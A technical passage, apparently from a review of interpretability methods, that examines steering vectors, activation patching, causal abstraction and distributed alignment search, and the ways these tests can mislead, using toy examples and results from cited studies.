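An experiment can still be valid if it uses an activation that the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Patching only part of an activation can do this. If natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disk.

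Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Suppose a later layer adds (4, 0) whenever the first entry of the activation exceeds 5, and ordinary text never takes that entry above 3. A large steering vector could push the entry above 5 and make token A likely through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. The experiment would still show that the vector controls the output, but not how the model normally arrives at A.

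Measuring the distance to natural activations doesn't reliably show whether steering recreated a state the model itself uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbor detected successes that used a hidden pathway with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The edited activations in those successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than those in successes that didn't use a hidden pathway.

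Liu and Chen got better results by checking later layers. They limited each later MLP neuron's activation to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

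In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions relied on neurons outside their range, which is reassuring for ordinary patching and moderate steering. But the largest pushes in this study were about five times the natural difference between two classes, so the result doesn't cover vectors 26 or 77 times the natural change.

### Comparing the shapes of activations and outputs

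Wurgaft and colleagues start from natural activations instead of a steering vector. They ask Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They average the activations over all questions with the same answer, which gives one average for each day of the week. Then they reduce the seven averages to 64 dimensions and fit a smooth closed curve through them. They call this curve the activation manifold. They do the same for months, and fit open curves for letters of the alphabet and for ages from 10 to 100.

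The behavior manifold is a second curve, fitted to the model's average output distributions for the same answers. To measure distances between distributions, they use the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of every probability first:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares sum to one, so distributions can be compared using ordinary geometry.

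Suppose the model always gives the correct day a probability of 0.90 and each of its two neighbors 0.05. The distance between its output distributions is then 0.76 for Monday and Tuesday, 0.97 for Monday and Wednesday, and 1 for Monday and Thursday. If the model always gave the correct day a probability of 1, every pair of days would be at distance 1, so the loop in the outputs comes entirely from the small probabilities of wrong days. Direct distances stop growing at 1, but distances along the curve keep growing because they add up many short steps.

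Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two curves in three ways. First, they correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. As a baseline, they replaced the distances along the activation curve with straight-line distances between the same activations.

The second was a steering experiment. To move from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along the activation curve or along a straight line between the endpoints. On the curve, the most likely answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday, while on the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. They measured how far each path's outputs were from the output curve.

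For the third comparison, they worked in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimizer to find activations that would produce it. An R² of 1 would mean that these activations lay exactly on the activation curve.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve / straight line | Straying from natural outputs, curve / straight line | R² with activation curve, optimized path / straight line |
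|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The correlations are the weakest of the three results, because any two curves that pass through the same items in the same order will have similar distances. For example, if one curve has four equally spaced items and another has the same items with the middle step twice as long as the others, their distances still have a correlation of 0.94. With 91 ages, irregularities like this largely average out. For letters and ages, the researchers also ordered the points on the activation curve by the true sequence rather than inferring the order from the data. The straight-line baseline is also at a disadvantage, because it compares direct distances in activations with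 distances along a curve in outputs. Comparing direct distances in both would be fairer.

The steering results are more convincing, since a point between two averages isn't guaranteed to produce a sensible output. However, steering along the curve changed only the 64 fitted dimensions of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced all of it. This confound may account for some of the nearly threefold difference in straying.

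The reverse experiment is good evidence too, because the optimizer started from a straight line and moved toward the curve. But it could search only the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, which made natural solutions easier to find. The R² for ages was 0.47, so much of that path still lay off the curve.

### What a match at layer 28 establishes

With only four layers left before the output, a close match between activations and outputs is not very surprising. At the final layer, differences between logits are linear functions of the normalized activation, so a loop of output distributions requires some kind of loop in the activations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to be sure that the model had finished computing the concept, so the match provides little evidence of how the model computed it.

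The same model seems to find its answer without using the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026), which shares several authors with the manifold paper, tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Around layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition. Later layers convert 14 into February. At the last token, probes don't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

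When Feucht and colleagues patched the part of the activation that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They also patched in the other direction, from questions about months into addition prompts. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers after patching.

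This passes a test much like the move-swap control, in a model that nobody had trained to write down its states. The same internal value, 14, leads to "February" when the model must later name a month and to "14" when it must give a number. A curve fitted at layer 28 could not have revealed this value, because by then the model has converted it into a month. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all of their experiments manipulate the output directly rather than an intermediate quantity.

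Their results still show that, at layer 28, natural activations are sufficient to produce the corresponding outputs, and that points between them produce natural outputs if they lie on the curve. This is an intervention match for many values of a concept at once, which is more than most steering experiments show. The results also show that a straight steering vector can pass through unnatural activations even when it starts and ends at natural ones. But an activation-level explanation at this layer is close to a restatement of the output-level one.

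The two studies are therefore compatible. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, but one inserted natural activations at layer 8 and the other at layer 28. A natural activation can be sufficient only once it contains what the later layers need. Layer 8 was probably too early for the translation task, and layer 28 is late enough that the answer is nearly finished. The layers in between are a better place to look for a state that the model uses.

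### A sequence of tests

These results suggest four tests for a steering vector.

1. **Natural activation.** Patch in the activation from a run in which the model shows the behavior by itself. Try every layer, and start with the layers just after the heads that seem to carry the information. If no single layer works, the state may be spread over several positions or layers.
2. **Natural scale.** Measure the length of the natural change at the layer where the patch works, and steer with a vector of that length. If the vector has to be much longer, report the ratio. A natural length doesn't guarantee a natural mechanism, so also check whether neurons in later layers stay within their usual ranges.
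3. **Matched controls.** Compare the vector with other directions of the same length, including a vector for another behavior and the natural change itself. Random directions alone are too easy to beat, as the Qwen results show.
4. **A later operation.** Find a later step that combines the supposed state with other information, and vary that information while keeping the edit fixed. The results should change in the way the proposed state predicts.

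The first two tests show whether steering resembles something that happens in the model without steering. The third shows whether the direction matters. Only the fourth gives direct evidence of a shared variable, and it can succeed even if the vector is somewhat too long. Interchange interventions extend the fourth test to a whole proposed algorithm.

For the dollars question, the later operation could be weighing the delay against the amount. Suppose impatience works as a penalty for each day of waiting, and an edit raises this penalty by 0.3 in log odds. The log odds of taking the ten dollars should rise by 0.3 if the hundred dollars arrive tomorrow and by 2.1 if they arrive in a week. A vector that only makes the immediate option more attractive would add the same amount in both cases. To find out which pattern occurs without steering, one can give the model a prompt that makes it impatient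 and measure the same two changes. If the prompt's effect grows with the delay and the vector's effect doesn't, the vector has not recreated the state that the prompt produces, even if both make the model choose the ten dollars.

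## How to test a proposed mapping by causal abstraction

Shih and colleagues could test their state edits because they knew the rule for the next state, so they could say in advance what the model should write. Causal abstraction extends this kind of test to any algorithm that someone proposes as an explanation of a network. The algorithm abstracts the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, one changes the network's activations, lets the network finish, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. In the second, one translates the change first, makes it in the algorithm, and lets the algorithm finish. With τ for the translation and i for the change, the condition is

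τ(network after i) = algorithm after τ(i)

### Swapping one variable

An algorithm can add three numbers x, y and z in two steps, first computing S = x + y and then outputting S + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set S to its source value, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

In a network that carries out this algorithm, some part of the activations must represent S. Copying that part from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too. The matched swaps in the algorithm and the network make up an interchange intervention, and the swap in the network is ordinary activation patching.

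Suppose two tiny networks each add two hidden units and always output the correct sum of x, y and z. In the first network, the units hold x + y and z. Copying the first unit from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12, which matches the algorithm. In the second network, the units hold x and y + z, so neither stands for S. Copying the first unit gives 4 + 5 = 9. Copying the second gives 1 + 11 = 12, which matches the algorithm by coincidence. If the source is (4, 5, 7) instead, the algorithm still outputs 12, but the network outputs 1 + 12 = 13.

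Because a single swap can mislead, researchers try many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If x, y and z can only be 0 or 1, there are 64 combinations of base and source. The first network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. The second network agrees on 50% if its first unit stands for S and on 37.5% if its second unit does, so a wrong mapping can score far above zero.

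An abstraction is exact only if the two sides agree on every intervention that the mapping covers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also defines approximate versions, in which the researcher chooses the interventions, a measure of distance between the two results, and a way to summarize the distances. For log odds, an average error is more informative than a count of exact matches.

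*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. The alignment map has to specify that, and most disputes about the method are about which map to choose.

### Learning the alignment map

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units are

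h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are 1.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the algorithm's first variable changes its answer to "true". Copying h₁ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "false". But the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true".

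The failure without the rotation is easy to overlook, because after copying h₁ the network's answer matches the algorithm's on 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source. Only four of these swaps should change the answer, and the network gets three of them right. Accuracy on the swaps that should change the answer is therefore worth reporting separately.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from data. It rotates the base and source activations, copies some coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more likely, keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers first had to choose the number of coordinates by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it. Grant and colleagues describe the method for any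 invertible map, with some coordinates set aside for activity that doesn't affect the behavior.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to small networks trained on the earlier matching task with two pairs of objects. In the first layer, DAS found a 100% accurate mapping for the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". The best mapping onto individual units was 73% accurate, and chance was about 50%.

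Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that the variable has the right name. In a second experiment, the task for BERT, an older Google language model, was to determine whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a part of the activations that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word implies the second". But a second rotation could split that part almost perfectly into one piece for each word, so the model had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the matching task, the same check gave only chance accuracy, so that network seems to represent the match itself. An apparent impatience variable might likewise turn out to be separate records of the delay and the amount.

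### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function instead of a rotation. They prove that any network then maps perfectly onto any algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
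3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network's units can be grouped in an order that matches the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. The fifth assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network.

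The adding task shows why this is possible. The activation identifies the input under the second assumption, so the map can compute S even if the network never does. After the swap, the map has S = 9 and z = 3 and must return an activation to the network. At least one activation makes the remaining layers output 12 under the third assumption, and an unrestricted map can return it. The map has then done the addition, and the network only reads out the result. The second adding network is an exception because it violates the second assumption: it has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), so no map can recover S from them.

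Sutter and colleagues' experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The task is indirect object identification, as in the John-and-Mary prompt. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The alignment map, a reversible neural network, reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights at every tested size, from 31 to 410 million parameters.

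Simpler maps became sufficient as training proceeded. The largest of these models began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% accuracy only later in training, and a linear map came close only for the fully trained model. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task, which suggests that its accuracy depends more on what the model has learned than the eight-layer map's does.

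Sutter and colleagues hesitate to draw that conclusion because they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn part of the task too. They can also miss variables that the model represents nonlinearly. In the matching task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the network no longer held the two comparisons there. But a nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate in all three layers. This could mean either that the linear map missed the comparisons or that the nonlinear map computed them.

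### Limiting what the map can do by itself

Most studies avoid the dilemma by allowing only linear maps or rotations. This is a natural choice for testing a claim about a steering vector or a probe, because the claim is already that the model represents the property as a direction. Sutter and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable when there are grounds to expect a linear representation. But those grounds have to come from other evidence, since linearity is now an assumption of the test.

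Another option is to count complexity against a map and report accuracy for maps of varying complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property instead of finding it in the activations. They never agreed on how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. Reporting accuracy this way would still have been informative here, since the untrained Pythia model needed a deep map, while a shallow one was enough for the trained model.

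Testing the map on new kinds of input is more demanding. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. If the map had captured a general variable for the order of the names, it should have worked with any names. The maps did generalize to unseen sentences with familiar names, so testing on new examples alone isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues ask for the same kind of test in their example of the child who learns with shapes and faces and then has to match arrows.

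Running the same search on a network with random weights measures how much the search can achieve without any learned algorithm. In the original experiments, DAS stayed at chance on small random networks. Its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input, because DAS then had more random structure to search through. The control network should therefore be the same size as the trained one. If a mapping scored 95% on a trained model and 90% on a copy with random weights, most of its accuracy would come from the search.

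### The dispute over inactive pathways

A rotation can also find a direction that gives the right answers through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how two unrelated directions can combine to produce this illusion.

Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 on ordinary inputs, although changing it would affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Copying the whole source activation (1, 0) into a base run with (−1, 0) leaves the second entry at 0 and has no effect on the output. Copying only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) turns the base activation into (0, 1). This changes the second entry to 1, so the output changes as if the model had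 been using the concept.

DAS can find such a diagonal because it searches for any direction that produces the required output. On the John-and-Mary task, Makelov and colleagues found one inside an MLP layer that plays almost no role in the known circuit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports from their results that copying along this direction lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole activation raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues expect many such illusions in MLP layers, because an MLP has many internal directions that don't affect its output. They consider the residual stream less vulnerable, and they found a direction there whose role they confirmed with further experiments.

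Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, replied in 2024 that a direction can be a faithful representation even if later layers ignore part of it, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In the two-entry example, suppose ordinary activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The diagonal is then exactly how the model represents the concept, even though later layers read only the second entry. Copying the whole activation now changes the output.

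Whole-activation patching therefore separates these two examples, but it doesn't settle every case. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the input changes the activation along (1, 0, 1), and the output is the dot product of the activation with (0, 2, 1). Copying a change of (1, 0, 1) raises the output by 1. Copying only its component along (1, 1, 0) adds (0.5, 0.5, 0), which also raises the output by 1. The effects are equal, even though the second comes entirely from the activation's second entry, which never changes on ordinary inputs.

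### When a direction does more than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz examined why directions learned by DAS often change the output more than the entire activation that contains them. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the first two-entry example, copying the component along (1, −1) gives (0, −1), which cancels the effect of the diagonal component when both are copied.

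On movie reviews, they changed the words that express the reviewer's opinion and measured the shift in the log odds of "terrible" over "great" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying the whole final activation reproduces this shift exactly, because the output depends only on that activation. Copying only one DAS direction in that activation produced about three times the shift. For a verb in the middle of the review, at layer 10, copying the whole activation produced 9% of the shift, and copying the DAS direction produced 86%. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect on the log odds than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

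Most of the excess comes from the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to reproduce the shift itself, the effect at the final activation was typically within 3% of the target. Inside the network, the effect of DAS trained toward the full shift still tended to exceed that of the whole activation, because a single location usually carries only part of the shift.

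The size of a DAS effect is therefore weak evidence either way about whether two explanations match. Suppose that, according to an output-level explanation, a prompt raises the log odds by 2, and a DAS direction raises them by 6. The excess may come from the training objective, so it doesn't refute the match. An effect of 2 wouldn't support the match much either if someone had trained the direction to produce it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned effect next to the effect of the whole activation at the same location, copied alone or together with one other part of the text. If the whole activation has no detectable effect, they don't count the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that location.

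### Linear maps that join unrelated features

*Parasite Features* continued the dispute by extending the illusion to directions that are active on ordinary inputs. In a parasite feature, the alignment map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that controls the output, although the model doesn't connect them.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. A negative second entry makes the verb singular, and a positive one makes it plural. All the sentences have singular subjects, so their second entry is −1. An invertible linear map can describe each activation by u, the first entry, and r, the second entry minus twice the first. If we change u from −1 to 1 and keep r fixed, the second entry rises from −1 to 3. Copying u from "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" therefore makes the verb plural, while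 the reverse swap keeps it singular. Gender seems to control the verb's number only because the map ties the two entries together.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map from gender to verb number, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates, and it had a strong effect on the verb. This is not the model's algorithm, because the model doesn't write plural verbs after "the woman".

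Their second case is more troubling because the proposed algorithm is plausible. It adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of these problems, but earlier work couldn't find the carry variable with rotations. Using the slightly more flexible map, they found a direction that gave the predicted answers with high accuracy.

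Two further tests suggest that the model doesn't use this direction to carry. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the map's two dimensions and recorded the answers. One diagonal separated problems with and without a carry, while the perpendicular diagonal determined whether the answer rose or fell by 10. By contrast, when they mapped the subject's number, a variable the model does use, prompts already lay in the region that produces their own answer, and one direction could both separate the inputs and control the output. In the second test, removing both dimensions of the carry map lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Other components may have compensated for the loss, and the model might still represent the carry nonlinearly. But high interchange accuracy wasn't enough to identify this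 direction as the model's carry variable.

### A test of the belief equation

An algorithm's variable can also be an output-level quantity, such as the log odds of a persona. Causal abstraction can then test whether a direction in the activations and an equation for the outputs describe the same internal quantity. For the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, the algorithm would have three steps:

1. Add the evidence from the N examples to the prior log odds of the persona.
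2. Add the effect of steering. The result is the belief, B.
3. If the persona would answer Yes to the new statement, set the log odds of Yes over No to B. If it would answer No, set them to −B.

Under the proposed mapping, a direction at layer 12 holds B. In the earlier worked example, B was 2m − 6 + √N, where m is the steering strength. Alternatively, this direction may carry only the effect of steering, while the examples affect the output by another route. The table gives each account's predicted log odds of the persona's answer after a swap.

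| Base run | Source of the direction's value | One belief variable | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 examples | 36 examples | 0 | −4 |
| 4 examples, steering at 1 | 36 examples | 0 | −4 |
| 36 examples | 4 examples, steering at 1 | −2 | 2 |

The two accounts predict different answers in the last row. If the direction holds the whole belief, the copied value replaces everything the 36 examples contributed. If the direction carries only the steering, the examples keep their effect and the steering adds 2.

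The base and source statements should sometimes call for opposite answers, so that a swap fails if it only carries over the word "Yes". The score should be the average error in log odds, since a belief's log odds can rise from −4 to −1 without changing the most likely answer. As with the function vectors, a failed swap at one layer would not rule out a belief variable at a later layer.

A learned map could create the variable it is meant to find, so one could start with the steering vector and a noise-adjusted probe before training any map. A learned map would have to work on new statements and wordings, do much better on the model than on a random network of the same size, and have an effect comparable to that of copying the whole activation. Removing the direction should make the examples much less effective. If the examples still changed the answers as before, the model would have to be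 using their evidence through another route or rebuilding the belief later.

Bigelow and colleagues didn't run this test. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure swaps in log odds, which is the right kind of score, but their experiments cover tasks such as grammar, sentiment and factual recall rather than beliefs about a persona.

If the results of the swaps matched the column for one belief variable and the swaps passed the controls, the steering vector and the equation would have a shared variable, the third grade of sameness. The equation's a·m would then describe a change in the same quantity that the examples change. If the results matched the column for separate routes, the equation's single belief would only summarize two influences that the model keeps separate. In either case, another algorithm might predict the same results for every swap tested.

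## How to find out whether other explanations fit equally well

Passing a test rules out explanations that predicted a different result, but other explanations may have predicted the same result. Even if an impatience vector and an output-level explanation agree on every swap, a different vector might raise the log odds just as much, or a different algorithm might fit the same swaps. Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. In each case, one has to check whether the alternative is a different explanation or the same one in another form.

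### Steering vectors that differ but have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't determine a unique steering vector. For a small steering vector v, the change in the logits is Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits. If moving along a direction u doesn't change the logits, then Ju = 0, and adding v + u has the same effect on the logits as adding v.

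For example, suppose we give the toy model's activations a third entry that the unembedding matrix multiplies by zero. Without normalization, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) change the logits by the same amounts, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20. Both work through the first entry and the 5 has no effect, so they aren't rival explanations.

We have to test real models to find out whether they have such directions. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so there may be no direction that leaves every logit unchanged even on one prompt. A direction perpendicular to v can also matter, as (0, −2) did in the original toy model.

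Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and scored the resulting texts with classifiers. When they added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, the scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they consider negligible. But this test is easy to pass if the steering vector is much longer than 1, because the addition then barely changes its direction. If the steering vector had length 10, for example, the cosine between the original and changed vectors would be 0.995.

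Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried adding perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. If the model ignored these, the logits would hardly move. In Qwen, these vectors moved the next-token logits 85% to 105% as far as steering had, and in Llama 54% to 84%. They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length moved the logits further, but geometry predicts this. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular one, so if the logits respond equally to all directions, adding should move them about 0.71 times as far as replacing. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. Some of the movement may be a shift common to all logits, which the softmax cancels, so the KL divergence would be a better measure.

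Their estimate that most directions don't affect the models' output has a similar problem, because it measures only which directions the activations vary in across 200 prompts. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, out of 4,096 in Llama, even if the others affect the output. The estimate also counts dormant directions as having no effect.

The experiments therefore show that classifier scores can't distinguish these vectors. The model may still respond to the added components, and the logits suggest that it does.

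Another comparison, by Venkatesh and Kurapath, comes closer to finding real alternatives. For each trait, they computed a second vector, the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores under the two vectors differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. Such similar scores could mean that both vectors produce the trait, which would be remarkable when they point in largely opposite directions, or that neither has much effect. The scores under each vector therefore also have to be compared with the unsteered model's.

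### How to tell a rival from an ignored component

Suppose v and v′ raise the log odds of the impatient letter equally. Their difference, v′ − v, contains everything that distinguishes them. One can add this difference, without rescaling it, both to ordinary activations and to activations already steered with v, because a nonlinear model may respond differently in the two cases.

| What adding the difference changes | Interpretation |
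|---|---|
| Nothing in later layers or the output | One explanation, with a component that the model ignores |
| Later layers, but not the output | Two routes to the same output, and so possible rivals |
| The output, but not these log odds | Two different interventions that the measure can't distinguish |

Even perpendicular vectors can steer a model for the same reason. A hundred mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one effective direction. If they are long enough, they can all steer the model through their small component along that direction. One can test this by removing that component from each vector and checking whether the rest still steers the model.

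### Several algorithms for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues used networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed all its circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections, and ran each one by itself. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to read the neurons in each of those 85 as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

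A smaller made-up network shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. Its first neuron adds the two inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 0.5, and sets any negative result to zero. The network's output is three times the first neuron's value minus four times the second's, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
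| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two readings of these neurons fit all the ordinary inputs. If the first neuron counts as "on" from 1 upward and the second only at 1.5, the first computes OR, the second computes AND, and the network outputs "OR but not AND". If the first counts as on only at 2 and the second from 0.5 upward, the first computes AND and the second computes OR.

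An interchange intervention can tell the two explanations apart. We run the network with both inputs at 0, but copy in the first neuron's value from a run in which both are 1. The neurons are then 2 and 0, and the network's output is 6, which counts as 1. This matches the algorithm's output if the first neuron is OR. If it were AND, the algorithm would have AND on and OR off, and would output 0.

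More than one explanation of the XOR network passed these swaps. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and found 159 mappings, at least one for each formula, that agreed with the network on every swap. Their search covered groups of neurons, so the problem isn't limited to the unrestricted alignment maps in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

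These counts are higher than the number of different algorithms, because they include the same algorithm placed in different neurons. We also can't use them to predict how many explanations would fit a language model. Language models are much larger, which should allow more explanations, but they also perform many tasks at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

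Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's answers may not need a unique explanation. But a claim that the model uses one particular direction or algorithm needs evidence against the others. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because several may be equally simple, and needing one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

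### Different circuits in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question had two steps, such as finding the country of the Eiffel Tower and then that country's capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one, such as "France" above "Paris".

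Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's logit had led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by at least 4. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results.

The neurons' effects nearly added up, which may explain the pattern. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five of them reverse it, so many different groups work, including some that share no neurons. If the lead is 4, it takes nine, and any two groups of nine overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. The apparent alternatives come from counting only changed answers, much as they came from a threshold in the persona example. Measuring the change in log odds would show that every neuron contributes.

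In another experiment, setting 12 neurons in a smaller model to zero reduced the lead of the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This result fits two explanations. The 12 neurons could carry information about the specific capital, or they could supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any question about capitals. When Yavuz replaced their values with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, which supports the second explanation.

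Different circuits can also be variants of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model reads A B C D and later A B C, and should then write D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that differed in how often they appeared in the training data. The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated the extraction with equally common tokens. But circuits extracted with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between rare and common tokens also worked.

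A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed that the two rules used different components. The same tests then detected differences in both circuits and functions.

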